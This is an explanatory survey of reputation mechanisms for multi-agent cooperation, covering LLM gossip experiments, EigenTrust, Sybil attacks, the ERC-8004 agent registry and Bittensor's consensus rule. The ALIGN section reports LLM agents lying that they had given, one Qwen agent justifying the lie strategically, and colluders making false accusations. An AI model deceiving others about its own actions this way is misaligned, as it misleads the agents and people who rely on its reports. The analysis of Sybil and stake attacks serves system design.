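In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied the leading eight norms under private, noisy and incomplete information, and found that the norms can become unstable because agents' opinions diverge. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) describes how Judging, one of the stricter norms, splits a population into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight.

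Later work suggests that less abrupt judgements can help. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the good and bad labels with a continuous scale. In this model, the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, mainly because they differ in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad one. This fits the example, because under Simple Standing, Carol would still have thought well of Alice. Missing information is also less of a problem in this model than in Nowak and Sigmund's, because it mostly slows the population's approach to a stable state without changing the outcome.

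*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* also argues for finer ratings. If agents keep numerical scores, one mistaken observation may lower a good agent's score without causing it to be rated as bad.

A network could also prevent these splits by giving each agent a single public trust score. A central judge could set the score, or the network could compute it from many agents' ratings without trusting any single judge, a method called reputation by consensus.

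### Gossip between language models

Zhu and colleagues tested whether LLM agents cooperate when gossip gives them a reason to. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient watches what the giver does and then posts a public message about it, in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and up to 150 words long. Before deciding whether to give, an agent reads the public messages and its own memories of earlier rounds.

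The main experiment was a donation game with nine agents, b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and told it that the game would go on indefinitely. They stopped the game after 36 rounds, one for each pair of agents, so each agent made only about four decisions to give or refuse. They ran every condition five times, with different random seeds, for each of eight models.

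They also replaced the written messages with a single signal, 0 or 1. In one version, all the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, the signals had no agreed meaning. The table shows the percentage of opportunities in which agents gave.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Signals with agreed meaning | Signals without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
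| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 |

Written gossip increased giving for every model. The last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models, never gave without gossip. The exact size of the increase is uncertain for some models, with standard errors of 22 points for Gemini and 24 for Qwen.

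Most models gave less when signals with no agreed meaning replaced written gossip. Once the agents knew what the signals meant, four of the eight models gave at least 99% of the time. The other four still gave less than with written gossip, though the runs varied too much to be sure of the difference for each model. Ordinary language therefore seems to help mainly because the agents already understand praise and criticism. Messages may also help some models by giving reasons for a judgement.

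The best evidence that the agents responded to incentives comes from changing the discount factor. With b = 5 and c = 1, giving can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least 0.2. When the discount factor was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from giving 0% of the time to 80%, and o4-mini went from 1% to 97%. Both models also gave at most 2% of the time when the instructions announced a last round, even with gossip.

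Some of the other models' cooperation had little to do with self-interest. GPT-4o Mini always gave when the discount factor was 0.1, and gave 96% of the time in the game with a known end. Kimi and Gemini gave about half the time at 0.1. A designer who saw only the main results could easily mistake this habit of giving for a response to reputation. Cooperation that depends on the habit would end if a later model lacked it or a different owner removed it.

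Gossip, in the form of reviews, had a similar effect in a simulated market with six buyers and six sellers. Sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner supplied high-quality goods 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. Buyers chose the more expensive customised product 95% of the time with reviews, up from 8% without. Agents running GPT-4o Mini earned about the same either way. In an investment game, agents running Kimi invested nothing with or without gossip.

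### Lies and hints in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The honest agents compared public messages with their own experience and became less willing to give to agents that had repeatedly refused. In a separate test, agents also gave less and less often to one silent agent that never gave.

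Another test let givers publish their own accounts of what they had done, alongside the recipients' reports. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still gave every time and reported it truthfully. But giving fell from 94% to 15% for LLaMA, from 73% to 22% for Kimi and from 69% to 0% for Qwen, and these models often claimed to have given when they hadn't. One Qwen agent justified its lie by arguing that it might work because later agents would be unsure whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues are right that their system still promotes cooperation for most models in this test, but the drop for these three is large.

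Even in theory, recipients have only a weak reason to tell the truth. Others treat a recipient according to what they hear about its own giving, so it neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. A small bribe, or the chance to harm a competitor, would be enough to make it lie. The rewards described earlier for reports that can't be checked could give recipients a stronger reason to be honest, although colluders could try to exploit those rewards too.

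The instructions also gave the agents considerable help. They told each giver that the recipient's message would remain on record and might affect how others treated it, and they explained how to test whether a strategy is an equilibrium. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini gave every time even without the explanation of equilibria. The weaker models were less predictable. Without the explanation, Gemini's giving rose from 60% to 91% and LLaMA's fell from 94% to 58%. The experiments therefore show that some models can follow a reputational incentive when the instructions point it out, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models would notice it themselves.

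Seven of the eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at both reasoning about reputation and manipulating it. The games are also small and simplified, with known payoffs and a permanent message log that everyone can read. A real network would need someone to maintain the log and a way to stop expelled agents from returning under new names.

### Choosing whom to deal with

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests RepuNet, a system that doesn't need a public log, on groups of 20 LLM agents. After each meeting, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner, gives it a score from −1 to 1 and decides whether to deal with it again. It can also share its opinion with other agents. Unlike ALIGN's agents, RepuNet's can meet the same partner repeatedly and avoid those they distrust.

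Ren and colleagues used three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and an investment game in which one agent could break a promise to share the proceeds. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds, as a percentage.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
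| Gossip but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Cooperation depended mostly on reputations based on direct experience. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. An agent that meets the same partners repeatedly can judge them for itself, so it has less need for other agents' opinions. Over time, the cooperative agents formed close groups and stopped dealing with the uncooperative ones.

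The agents also rarely criticised others. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive. Positive gossip can help agents find good partners but gives little warning about bad ones.

RepuNet is weaker evidence than ALIGN about self-interested agents. Ren and colleagues instructed some agents to care about collective welfare, and the main experiments used GPT-4o Mini, which in Zhu and colleagues' tests gave even when it had no selfish reason to. Reputation clearly mattered, because cooperation collapsed without RepuNet. But the results don't show whether an entirely selfish population would have started cooperating.

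### Learning to cooperate from scratch

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about gossip, trust and punishment, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their agents' cooperation. Cooperation is harder to learn for a program that starts without this knowledge. If it gives to another agent, the recipient rates it, the rating affects how a third agent treats it, and that agent's behaviour affects further ratings. Many rounds may pass before the program gets anything back, and by then it is hard to tell which action was responsible.

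*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning method for this problem. The learner watches the other agents and models how each one acts and rates others. It uses these models to calculate how a small change in its behaviour would affect its future income through the whole chain of ratings. It gets no extra reward for having a good reputation, and nobody tells it what a high or low rating means.

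In the main test, the learner played with two fixed agents. One always refused to give, while the other gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. To receive more from the second agent, the learner had to earn a good reputation and give that agent good ratings. The learner reached 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would have produced. Two standard methods that learn only from the rewards they receive, one with an added bonus for good reputation, ended up giving almost nothing.

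The result fell to 79% when no pair could meet twice. The learner still acted sensibly towards others, but it rated everyone the same regardless of what they had done. This is a significant weakness because networks whose agents rarely meet again depend most on informative ratings. If every agent learned to rate this way, there would be no useful reputations to respond to.

Lin and colleagues' other agents never learned or changed, so the experiment shows that a newcomer can fit into a population that already has a reputation system, but not that a population can create one. Geng and colleagues come closer to showing that, because all the agents in their simulations learn at once. Agents that all began by refusing to cooperate could learn to follow each of the leading eight. Random variation in the agents' experiences can help them stop refusing, even though universal refusal is an equilibrium.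 However, Geng and colleagues supplied the rule for judging behaviour, so the agents only had to learn how to act under it.

Cooperation is much harder when agents have to learn both how to assign ratings and how to respond to them. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which agents learning both from scratch failed to cooperate. Cooperation emerged only when the researchers added some agents with a fixed strategy, or gave each learner an extra reward for strategies that did well against copies of themselves. The extra reward requires control over how every agent learns, which nobody has in a network of separately owned agents. Adding agents with a fixed strategy is more practical, since anyone willing to bear the cost could run them.

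## Can reputations be trusted when anyone can create new identities?

The agents in these reputation experiments kept the same names throughout, and each name stood for one agent. In an open network, one owner can register a hundred agents, have them rate each other highly, and abandon any that get a bad record. A public trust score is useful only if the network can cope with this.

### Computing trust without a judge

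File-sharing networks faced this problem in the early 2000s, when anyone could join anonymously and some members answered almost every search with fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed that members compute a trust score for everyone from their ratings of each other, giving more weight to raters with high scores.

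Each member rates the others it has downloaded from by subtracting its bad downloads from its good ones, and counts any negative result as 0. It then divides its ratings by their total so that they add up to 1. Without this step, a member could gain influence just by handing out enormous ratings. The network gives everyone an equal score to begin with and repeatedly applies the formula

new score of k = sum over all raters i of (i's score × i's rating of k)

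until the scores stop changing. In a simulation with 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose A has had three more good downloads than bad ones from B, and one more from C, so its ratings are 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. B has dealt only with A and rates it 1. C rates A and B 0.5 each. All three start with a score of 1/3, so A's next score is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at about 0.47 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.12 for C.

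Now suppose B and C start rating only each other. Nobody rates A any more, so its score drops to 0 at once, while B and C pass all the trust back and forth between them. EigenTrust prevents this by anchoring the scores to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. In each round, a fixed fraction a of all trust goes to them directly:

new score of k = (1 − a) × (the sum above) + a × (k's share of the anchor).

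The table shows the scores with and without an anchor, where a is 0.2 and A is the only pre-trusted member.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, no anchor | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Original ratings, with anchor | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| B and C rate only each other, no anchor | 0 | B and C share 1 | |
| B and C rate only each other, with anchor | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| The same, after A has bad downloads from both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

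Even with the anchor, B and C hold 0.8 of the trust as long as A rates them positively. A's ratings must add up to 1, so A passes on all its trust even if its opinion of the others is only slightly positive. But once A has no positive ratings left, the algorithm assigns A's trust to the pre-trusted members, which here means A itself, and the pair's scores fall to 0. Without an anchor, A could not have reduced the pair's share.

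The network assigns several others to compute each member's score, because members can't be trusted to report their own, and settles disagreements by majority vote. In simulations where up to 70% of members supplied fake files without colluding, about 10% of downloads were fake under EigenTrust, mostly because honest members made mistakes. Those simulations assumed that the scores were computed correctly. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a colluding group with more than 40% of the membership could corrupt the votes, and that one attacker could control that share by creating thousands of members.

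EigenTrust therefore doesn't need anyone to judge individual agents, but someone still has to choose the pre-trusted members, and the scores become unreliable if one of them joins a colluding group.

### One owner, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave a name to attacks in which one party runs many false identities to gain influence, and showed how hard they are to prevent. A network could try to limit false identities by making each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member could create 50 identities. If the network doesn't test all the identities at the same moment, even one slow computer can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of identities.

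Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from creating many identities. Suppose the network accepts any identity that ten members vouch for. An attacker with ten identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times instead of all at once, even an attacker with a single weak computer can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

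Douceur concluded that a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks without some central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. The authority may be easy to overlook, as when a network identifies members by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that allocate them. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely, but ensuring that nobody gets two certificates usually takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

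A network may be able to tolerate false identities if they don't help their owner. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that false identities can help their owner under any symmetric method of computing reputation, meaning one that looks only at the pattern of ratings and treats all members alike. An attacker can copy the entire network using false identities, with the same ratings between them. The attacker then owns a copy of the most trusted member, with the same score as the original.

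Methods that measure trust from a particular member's position can resist false identities better. One such method treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores member C by how much could flow from member A to C through all the pipes. C can create false identities and add any number of pipes among them, but any flow from A must still reach them through ratings that honest members gave, so C can't raise its own score this way.

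The anchored version of EigenTrust also has a starting point, but it gives only partial protection. Suppose an attacker receives trust x from honest members and passes it all to a false identity, which passes it back. With a = 0.2, 64% of the trust survives each round trip, so the attacker's score becomes x(1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …), or about 2.8x. More false identities wouldn't raise the score further.

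The pipe method also has a drawback, because the score depends on who is asking. A and B may then disagree about C, and such private disagreements can destabilise cooperation based on reputation. The members could avoid this by all measuring from the same starting point, but then they would all have to trust that point.

### Starting again under a new name

An owner with only one agent can also cheat, then discard the agent's name and return as a newcomer. In 2001 Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players can change their names freely. They found that no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a record. If the network treated newcomers as well as established members, a cheater could escape the consequences of a bad record by changing names.

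In the donation game, an agent that refuses to give and then changes its name loses out only to the extent that others are less willing to give to newcomers. If the donor gives up c = 1, the recipient gains b = 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, others must refuse newcomers at least 37% of the time to deter this. The same threshold applies to the probability of knowing a recipient's record under image scoring. Honest newcomers are refused too, and every refusal loses a joint gain of 2.

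EigenTrust puts newcomers at a disadvantage by giving them a score of 0. So that newcomers can earn a higher score, members choose a source with a score of 0 about 10% of the time. Friedman and Resnick suggested avoiding this disadvantage by having a trusted intermediary issue each person a single lifelong pseudonym, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This protects privacy but again needs a central authority.

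Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, list other ways for AI agents to get started, such as depositing more money, doing low-risk work first or completing demonstration tasks. They also propose separate reputations for different kinds of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has done 30 security audits, 85% of which passed expert review. A client that needs a security audit should prefer the second agent, although the first would probably have the higher overall score. Separate reputations also stop an owner from building a good name on easy work and using it to win valuable jobs of another kind. But an agent becomes a newcomer again whenever it takes up a new kind of work. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the proposal.

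### What happened when Ethereum tried it

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard that gives AI agents a public identity and a record of feedback, so that agents with different owners can decide whether to deal with each other. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and piece of feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

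The standard has three registries. In the identity registry, an owner gets a token for each agent, and the token can link to a file describing the agent and its services. In the reputation registry, anyone except an agent's registered owner or operators can give the agent a numerical score, with labels the reviewer chooses. The third registry is for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put it into use on these blockchains by the end of the study.

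| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service (%) | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil (%) | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers (%) | 41.4 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it (%) | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |
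| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders or copies. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a file, and 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, used the same description of a trading agent. Xiong and colleagues describe the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live service, but they counted the services listed in the files without testing whether they worked, so the share of working agents may be lower.

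The reputation scores were very easy to manipulate. The registry can report an agent's average rating, and reviewers can enter almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0. Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't help much, because one rating of 100 would still lift the typical agent's average above 90. The cost in the table is the transaction fee for one rating.

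The standard's specification warns that this raw average is vulnerable to Sybil identities. Users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count instead of trusting the average, but the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet. Filtering ratings by label doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers used the same label for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

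### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money. They flagged any group of reviewers whose money came from the same source, directly or through other reviewers. They also linked accounts across the three blockchains, but ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

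This method can flag honest reviewers. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first money from the same exchange account, and the study doesn't mention excluding such accounts. A company might also fund accounts for unrelated users. The flagged percentages therefore show the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, which doesn't prove that those reviewers are fake.

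The method can also miss false identities, because an owner can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. The main flagging rule does not count funding through contracts, so it could easily miss such a group.

The reviewers' behaviour also suggests that much of the feedback was coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Ordinary customers are unlikely to produce that pattern. But coordinated feedback isn't always meant to boost an agent. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on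 BNB Smart Chain. Some groups of reviewers may have been automated rating services, and the study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of the ratings.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can count. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
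- Require evidence of a payment or a completed task, and check it.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, for example through deposits that reviewers can lose.
- Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and limit each group's influence.

The first two changes would make the registry more useful even if every reviewer were honest. The others are harder to get right. A median withstands a minority of false ratings, but flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the feedback on two of the three blockchains. An owner could produce evidence of payment by having its false customers pay its agent, which would cost little more than the transaction fees because the owner keeps the money. Owners who know that the network groups accounts by funder can use different funders. Verified identity would be harder to evade, but it would require an authority, which the standard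 was meant to avoid.

### Making agents put money at risk

If an agent can easily replace its reputation, the network can require a stake, which is money that the agent locks up and forfeits if caught cheating. (Some networks also use stakes as voting weight.) An agent does at least as well by staying honest if

probability of detection × (stake + lost future business) ≥ gain from cheating.

Suppose an agent could gain 100 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. If it can return under a new name without losing future business, only the loss of its stake can deter it, so the stake must be at least 100/0.5 = 200. If being caught would also cost it future business worth 80, a stake of 120 would be enough. If the chance of being caught were only 10%, the stake and future business together would have to be worth at least 1,000.

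Fake reputations weaken this deterrent. An agent that can buy a good score for less than a cent loses very little future business when it abandons its name, so the stake has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

Stakes also depend on detecting cheating reliably. If the network wrongly punishes honest agents 5% of the time, honesty lowers an agent's chance of losing its stake by only 45 percentage points, from 50% to 5%. The stake must then be at least 100/0.45, or about 222, and an honest agent loses about 11 per job on average. Somebody also has to decide who cheated. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) records agents' stakes and penalties on a blockchain, but a central orchestrator assigns the tasks and evaluates the results.

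### When a good reputation makes cheating tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses a fuller model in which an agent with a better reputation handles more of its clients' money. This gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal. Its reputation consists of its average score and the length of its record, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money and starts again with almost no reputation.

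A simplified case, in which reputation changes very slowly, shows how the two effects compete. Suppose the agent earns a fee of 0.06 per unit of business, can steal 0.7 per unit, pays 0.05 to re-enter the market and has a discount factor of 0.9. The fees from one unit of business in every future period are worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 today, less than the 0.7 it could steal now. The re-entry cost keeps the agent honest until its business exceeds about 45% of the maximum, after which it does better by cheating. A client who chose the agent with the best reputation, without considering anything else, would therefore get one with a strong reason to steal.

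A stake of 0.1 per unit of business removes this temptation. It reduces the net gain from stealing to 0.6 per unit. If locking up the stake costs the agent 3% of its value each period, the agent's future fees are worth 0.57 per unit. That is slightly less than 0.6, but the cost of re-entry now exceeds the difference, so even the busiest agent does better by staying honest.

Honest agents never forfeit their stake, but in the example it still costs them 5% of their fees. Gatta and colleagues also show that a larger stake never makes agents that stay honest work harder, and may reduce their effort, because better service wins future business and the stake makes that business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating, and suggest paying interest on it. A stake is also another form of dues, because an honest newcomer with little money may be unable to join.

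A larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business if locking up money is expensive enough, because the cost of the stake reduces the value of staying honest. In the simplified case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, but only because Gatta and colleagues assume that honest work remains profitable after the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens when stakes are large enough to make honest work unprofitable.

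The model also assumes that a cheating agent always loses its stake. If clients detected only half of the thefts, an agent with a stake of 0.1 would lose only 0.05 per theft on average, and the busiest agent in the example would again do better by stealing. The model also leaves out false ratings. An owner who could buy a good reputation after each theft would recover business much faster than in the model, so the required stake would be even larger.

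## Does paying agents by consensus reward good work?

A stake deters bad work only if somebody decides which work was bad. Bittensor, an open network that pays for AI services in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, gives the most say in that decision to the agents with the most money at stake. In March 2026 it was issuing new tokens worth about $1.2 million a day, according to Maymin's *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

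Bittensor consists of subnets, each of which pays for one kind of work, such as writing text, running models or predicting how proteins fold. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets, with up to 256 participants in each. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each subnet's owner, usually its creator, decides what the miners must do and how the validators should test them. People who hold TAO can stake it with a validator and receive a share of the validator's income.

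Until October 2026, miners received 41% of each subnet's new tokens, validators and their backers 41%, and the owner 18%. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners can now change the split once a week, as long as miners get at least 33%, validators no more than 50% and the owner no more than 33%.

### The argument for a market in intelligence

In *BitTensor*, Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2020) proposed a market where AI systems would price one another's output. Rao's *Bittensor*, the version of this white paper on the network's website, argues that developers normally compete to score highest on narrow tests, so the best system gets nearly all the rewards and a useful but second-best system earns nothing. Only large companies can afford to compete this way. A market could instead pay many smaller systems for whatever each one adds.

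In the original design, participants ran neural networks that used one another's outputs as inputs. Each participant scored each peer by how much worse its own results would be without that peer, which is the same idea as the difference reward. But the blockchain records only the scores and can't inspect the networks behind them, so participants could give high scores to themselves and their friends.

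Rao's remedy was to reduce the pay of any participant not trusted by the holders of a majority of the stake. At the white paper's settings, a participant trusted by holders of 60% of the stake would keep 73% of its ranking, and one trusted by holders of 40% would keep 27%. Any score above 0 counted as trust. The present network still relies on a majority but limits the size of each score instead. It has also moved back towards ordinary tests, because each subnet's owner now defines a task and how it is scored.

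A network that sells file storage doesn't need a vote on quality, because it can use cryptographic proofs to check that a miner still has the file. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the technical description of the current rule, argues that generated content is different because validators can reasonably disagree about how good it is.

In *HadAgent*, Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues (2026) call Bittensor's consensus "fundamentally subjective" and propose checking an agent's work by having another agent run the same model on the same input with the same settings. The two outputs must match exactly. In tests, their prototype caught every altered record and raised no false alarms. However, this check shows only that an agent ran the model it promised to run, not whether the answer was good or whether another model would have given a better one.

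### From scores to pay

The rule that turns validators' scores into payments is called Yuma Consensus. It runs about every 72 minutes, in five steps:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
2. For each miner, the algorithm finds the highest score that has the support of at least half the stake. A validator supports a score if it gave the miner that much or more.
3. The algorithm cuts any higher score down to this benchmark.
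4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results. Each miner's share of the miners' pool is its total divided by the sum of all the miners' totals.
5. Each validator receives bonds in a miner, in proportion to its stake times its remaining score. The bonds entitle it to a part of the validators' pool, which is larger if the miner earns more.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. B and C, who together hold 60% of the stake, both give at least 0.3, but only C gives more, so the benchmark is 0.3. The algorithm cuts C's score to 0.3, which lowers the miner's total from 0.41 to 0.26. The table shows how this changes the validators' bonds in the miner at the network's default settings.

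| Validator | Stake (%) | Score | Score after the cut | Share of bonds without the cut (%) | Share of bonds with the cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 31 |
| B | 35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 26 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 55 | 29 |

The cut stops C from getting more than half the bonds by exaggerating, and C ends up with no more per unit of stake than B. C also wastes 0.6 of the total score of 1 that it could have divided among other miners.

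The rule protects less well against unfairly low scores. If C had given the miner 0, the benchmark would have dropped to 0.2 and the miner's total to 0.15. According to Bittensor's documentation, a dishonest minority can't lower the benchmark for an honest miner, but this is true only if the honest validators agree with one another. Even then, the miner loses the part of its total that the minority would have contributed.

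### What a majority of the stake can do

Suppose one validator holds 51% of a subnet's stake and scores its own miner 1 and every other miner 0. The other miners have the support of at most 49% of the stake, so their benchmarks are 0 and they earn nothing. The majority holder's miner takes the whole miners' pool, even if it does no work. If no other validator has bonds in that miner, the majority holder takes the whole validators' pool too. Under the 41/41/18 split, the majority holder and its miner would then receive 82% of the rewards, and the subnet's owner would get the rest.

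A validator with 49% of the stake that tried the same thing would earn nothing if all the others scored honestly, because its miner's benchmark would be 0. The white paper therefore claims that the system can resist collusion by up to half the stake.

The current documentation gives a less optimistic assessment. Honest validators disagree about the quality of real work, which makes it easier to hide dishonest scores among honest ones. Bittensor's developers simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest agents held 60% of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side had to produce 60% of the useful work if validators on the same side agreed exactly, and 73% if their scores typically varied by 40% of the average. According to the documentation, scores on the network typically vary by 20% to 40%, and at the upper end of that range an attacker with 40% of the stake and at least 30%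 of the useful work can gain a majority over time.

The simulations also suggest that validators need a substantial share of the rewards. The honest side had to produce 73% of the useful work when validators received half the rewards, but 82% when they received none. An owner who uses the new freedom to move rewards from validators to miners may therefore make the subnet easier to attack.

All these simulations assume that honest validators' scores are right on average. If honest validators share a mistake, the rule rewards them for it, as other rules that pay for agreement do.

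### Why copying other validators can pay

Bittensor's user guide, also titled *Yuma Consensus*, says the rule rewards evaluations that "predict the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations". The easiest way to predict other validators' scores is often to copy them from the public blockchain.

In the example, A could copy the benchmark of 0.3 in the next round without looking at the miner's work. If B and C repeated their scores, A's share of new bonds in the miner would rise from 31% to 40%. A would also save the computing power needed to test miners, so it could offer its backers a larger part of its income than an honest competitor could.

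The traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model face the same temptation. If most validators copied each other's scores, the scores would stop responding to the miners' work. A miner that improved would get no more pay, and a good new miner might never start earning.

Bittensor's main defence is to delay the disclosure of scores. Under a procedure called commit–reveal, validators submit encrypted scores, which the network decrypts later, so copiers can see only old scores. If the miner's quality falls during the delay and the honest validators lower their scores to 0.1, a copier that still reports 0.3 wastes 0.2 of its total score, which it could have given to better miners. The delay helps only if the miners' relative quality changes in the meantime, because otherwise the old scores are still accurate.

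The network also rewards validators for finding good miners early, because bonds normally move only 10% of the way towards their new value in each round. Suppose two validators with equal stakes are the only ones with bonds in a miner, and one scored it highly long before the other. Seven rounds (a little over eight hours) after the second validator starts scoring it highly, the first still holds 74% of the bonds. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes an optional feature, "liquid alpha", that ties validators' income more closely to the performance of the miners they choose. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a later version of the consensus rule that lets each bond adjust at its own speed.

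Bittensor's developers are also preparing an option called Null Consensus. In subnets that chose it, the validator with the most stake would alone set the miners' pay, and all validators would earn in proportion to their stakes. Validators would no longer earn extra by copying, but they wouldn't earn extra by testing carefully either.

### What two years of records show

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held enough stake to control the vote. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, but their data come from a public blockchain, so others can check these figures.

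The 90% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated the voting was, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own many wallets and one validator can vote with many people's money.

Lui and Sun then measured how closely rewards followed stake and "performance". A correlation of 1 would mean that rewards rose and fell exactly in step with the other measure, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

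| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| "Performance" and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and "performance" | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

They conclude that the network rewards stake more than quality. Their correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Validators' rewards rise with stake because the rule multiplies each validator's scores by its stake. The rule doesn't use a miner's own stake, but the network's model adds rewards to the recipient's stake, so some miners may have a large stake because they earned a lot, rather than earning a lot because they had a large stake.

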